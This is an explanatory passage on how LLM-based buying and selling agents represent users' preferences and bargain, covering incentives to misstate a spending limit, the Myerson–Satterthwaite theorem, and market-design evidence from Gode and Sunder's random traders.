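Agents built on large language models can decide what to buy as well as how much to bid. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes them as a third wave of automation in markets, after electronic order books and high-speed trading. The agents search for goods, negotiate and pay with little or no human involvement.

An agent like this is a private advocate, since the shops keep their own rules. The user makes a request in ordinary words, so Ruth might ask for a dining table that seats six, costs at most $500 and arrives by Friday. That leaves out most of her type, such as whether she would pay $150 more for oak. Aldridge argues that agents can easily report how much a few features matter, but not a full ranking of everything on offer. Ruth's agent could report that price matters twice as much to her as delivery time.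 With simple weights like these, it couldn't report that a second table is worthless to her, or that one table is worth more because it matches her chairs.

Whether Ruth should be honest about the $500 depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose $500 is the most that any table is worth to her. An oak table worth $500 to her costs $490, and a pine one worth $420 costs $300. An agent that buys the best table within her limit will choose the oak one, which leaves her $10 better off. If she claims that her limit is $350, it buys the pine one and she gains $120. Like the florist's automatic bidder, this agent maximises value under a spending limit, so Ruth does better by lying. An agent that looked for the largest gap between value and price would buy the pine table if she were honest, but it would need to know what each table is worth to her, which is much harder to explain than a limit.

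Agents don't remove the obstacles to bargaining either. Suppose Erika sends an agent to sell her piano, worth $500 to her, and Peter sends one to buy it, worth $700 to him. If each agent serves its client well, Erika's has the same reason she had to ask for too much, and Peter's has the same reason he had to offer too little. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore applies to the agents as it did to their clients. Aldridge writes of such results that "only their cost moves". Peter's agent also has to keep his $700 limit secret. If Erika's agent learned it by asking, or guessed it from something his agent wrote, it could ask for $690. A bidder who enters a maximum on eBay doesn't run this risk, because the site reveals only the current price.

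The common technical standards for these agents cover how they use tools, make payments and prove who they are. Aldridge notes that none of them covers who gets something scarce. If fifty agents want the last table, who gets it depends on the shop's own rule. Aldridge proposes a method that matches buyers to goods by their feature weights. Its guarantee holds only under certain conditions, but a designer can check beforehand whether it will fail.

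Some older evidence suggests that the rules of a market matter more than the skill of the traders. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated traders who made random offers and were barred only from trading at a loss. In a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers keep naming prices until they agree, these traders achieved nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did. Aldridge takes this as a reason to focus on market design when software does the trading.

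But those experiments measured the total gain, and a user also cares about her own share. If a piano is worth $500 to Erika and $700 to Peter, selling it to him for $510 is as efficient as selling it for $690. Peter gains $190 at the first price and $10 at the second, so he has good reason to care which agent bargains for him.
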